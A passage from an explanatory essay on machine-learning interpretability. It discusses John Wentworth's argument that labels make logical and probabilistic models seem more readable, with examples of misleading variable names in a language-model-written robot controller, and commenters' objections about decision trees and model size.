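Kohler and colleagues consider their measures sound because the results agree with earlier user studies, for example in ranking trees above neural networks on time. But the researchers did not test any of their policies on people, and neither measure depends much on what the numbers do. Reversing every sign in the CartPole program would make it push the cart away from the falling pole, but it would take the same time to run and be almost the same size, so it would count as equally interpretable. It would also be about as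 easy to work through by hand, and the measures are meant to capture only that.

### Names and numbers

The misleading "balance" in the scheduling program illustrates a more general objection. John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that models built from logic or probability look readable mostly because of their labels. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the sidewalk wet and slippery. The mathematics doesn't use these words, so replacing them with random strings would leave the model's answers unchanged but make it look much less interpretable.

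Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, takes interpretability to mean connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. He says people are no better able to check whether a node labeled "tree" really represents trees than whether a neuron in a neural network does, and the node's label, which the neuron lacks, can give them false confidence.

The running robot's program from Bosio and colleagues supports his point. According to a line at the top, the program receives 17 numbers, eight positions followed by nine velocities. If the numbers arrive in that order, the fourth, fifth and sixth are all positions, but the program names them "vel". The next three, named "ang_vel", are two positions and one velocity. The language model chose these names, and the optimizer tuned the constants to the actual inputs. The robot still runs at 2.5 meters per second, but a reader who trusts the names will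 misunderstand how the program controls it.

Wentworth's objection is weaker for inputs that people measure and define themselves. A lender can check "card utilization" against the balance and the limit, but nobody defined what a learned node inside a large model should mean. Labels on inputs can still be wrong, as with heart rate in the pneumonia data.

This problem is separate from the one with thresholds and constants. Renaming "low age" to "x3" on the credit scorecard would hide from a regulator that the lender uses age, but it wouldn't change any verdicts, as moving the threshold would. The asthma weight had a dangerous value despite its accurate label, and the running robot's values work despite their misleading labels, so a reader has to check both names and numbers to find both faults.

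Several people who replied to Wentworth thought he had gone too far. A program-synthesis researcher pointed to decision trees that imitate neural networks, including those made by VIPER, and argued that such a tree is already more interpretable than the network because people can trace its decisions. The experiment by Slack and colleagues supports this, since people did better with the tree even though the inputs had names like a and b. People can trace a decision without meaningful labels, but they usually need them to judge whether the decision is acceptable.

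Another commenter objected that size matters. A model with five unlabeled parameters is obviously easier to understand than a neural network with 5,000 for the same task, but if the counts were a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model would be easy to understand. The commenter suggested a milder title, to the effect that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too". Wentworth accepted that such systems may differ in degree, being more interpretable than neural networks, but maintained that both have the same central problem.

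The participants disagreed most about large programs. One doubted that a decision tree able to imitate GPT-3 would be readable, since a person could trace any one output but couldn't predict the next without running the tree. The program-synthesis researcher replied that the same is true of any large software system. Wentworth agreed and added that variables in human-written programs also come to mean something other than their names suggest, which causes many ordinary bugs. Someone else gave epidemic simulators as an example of large models that people can still understand piece by piece. CovidSim is one such model, though researchers needed thousands of runs to find which of its parameters mattered most.
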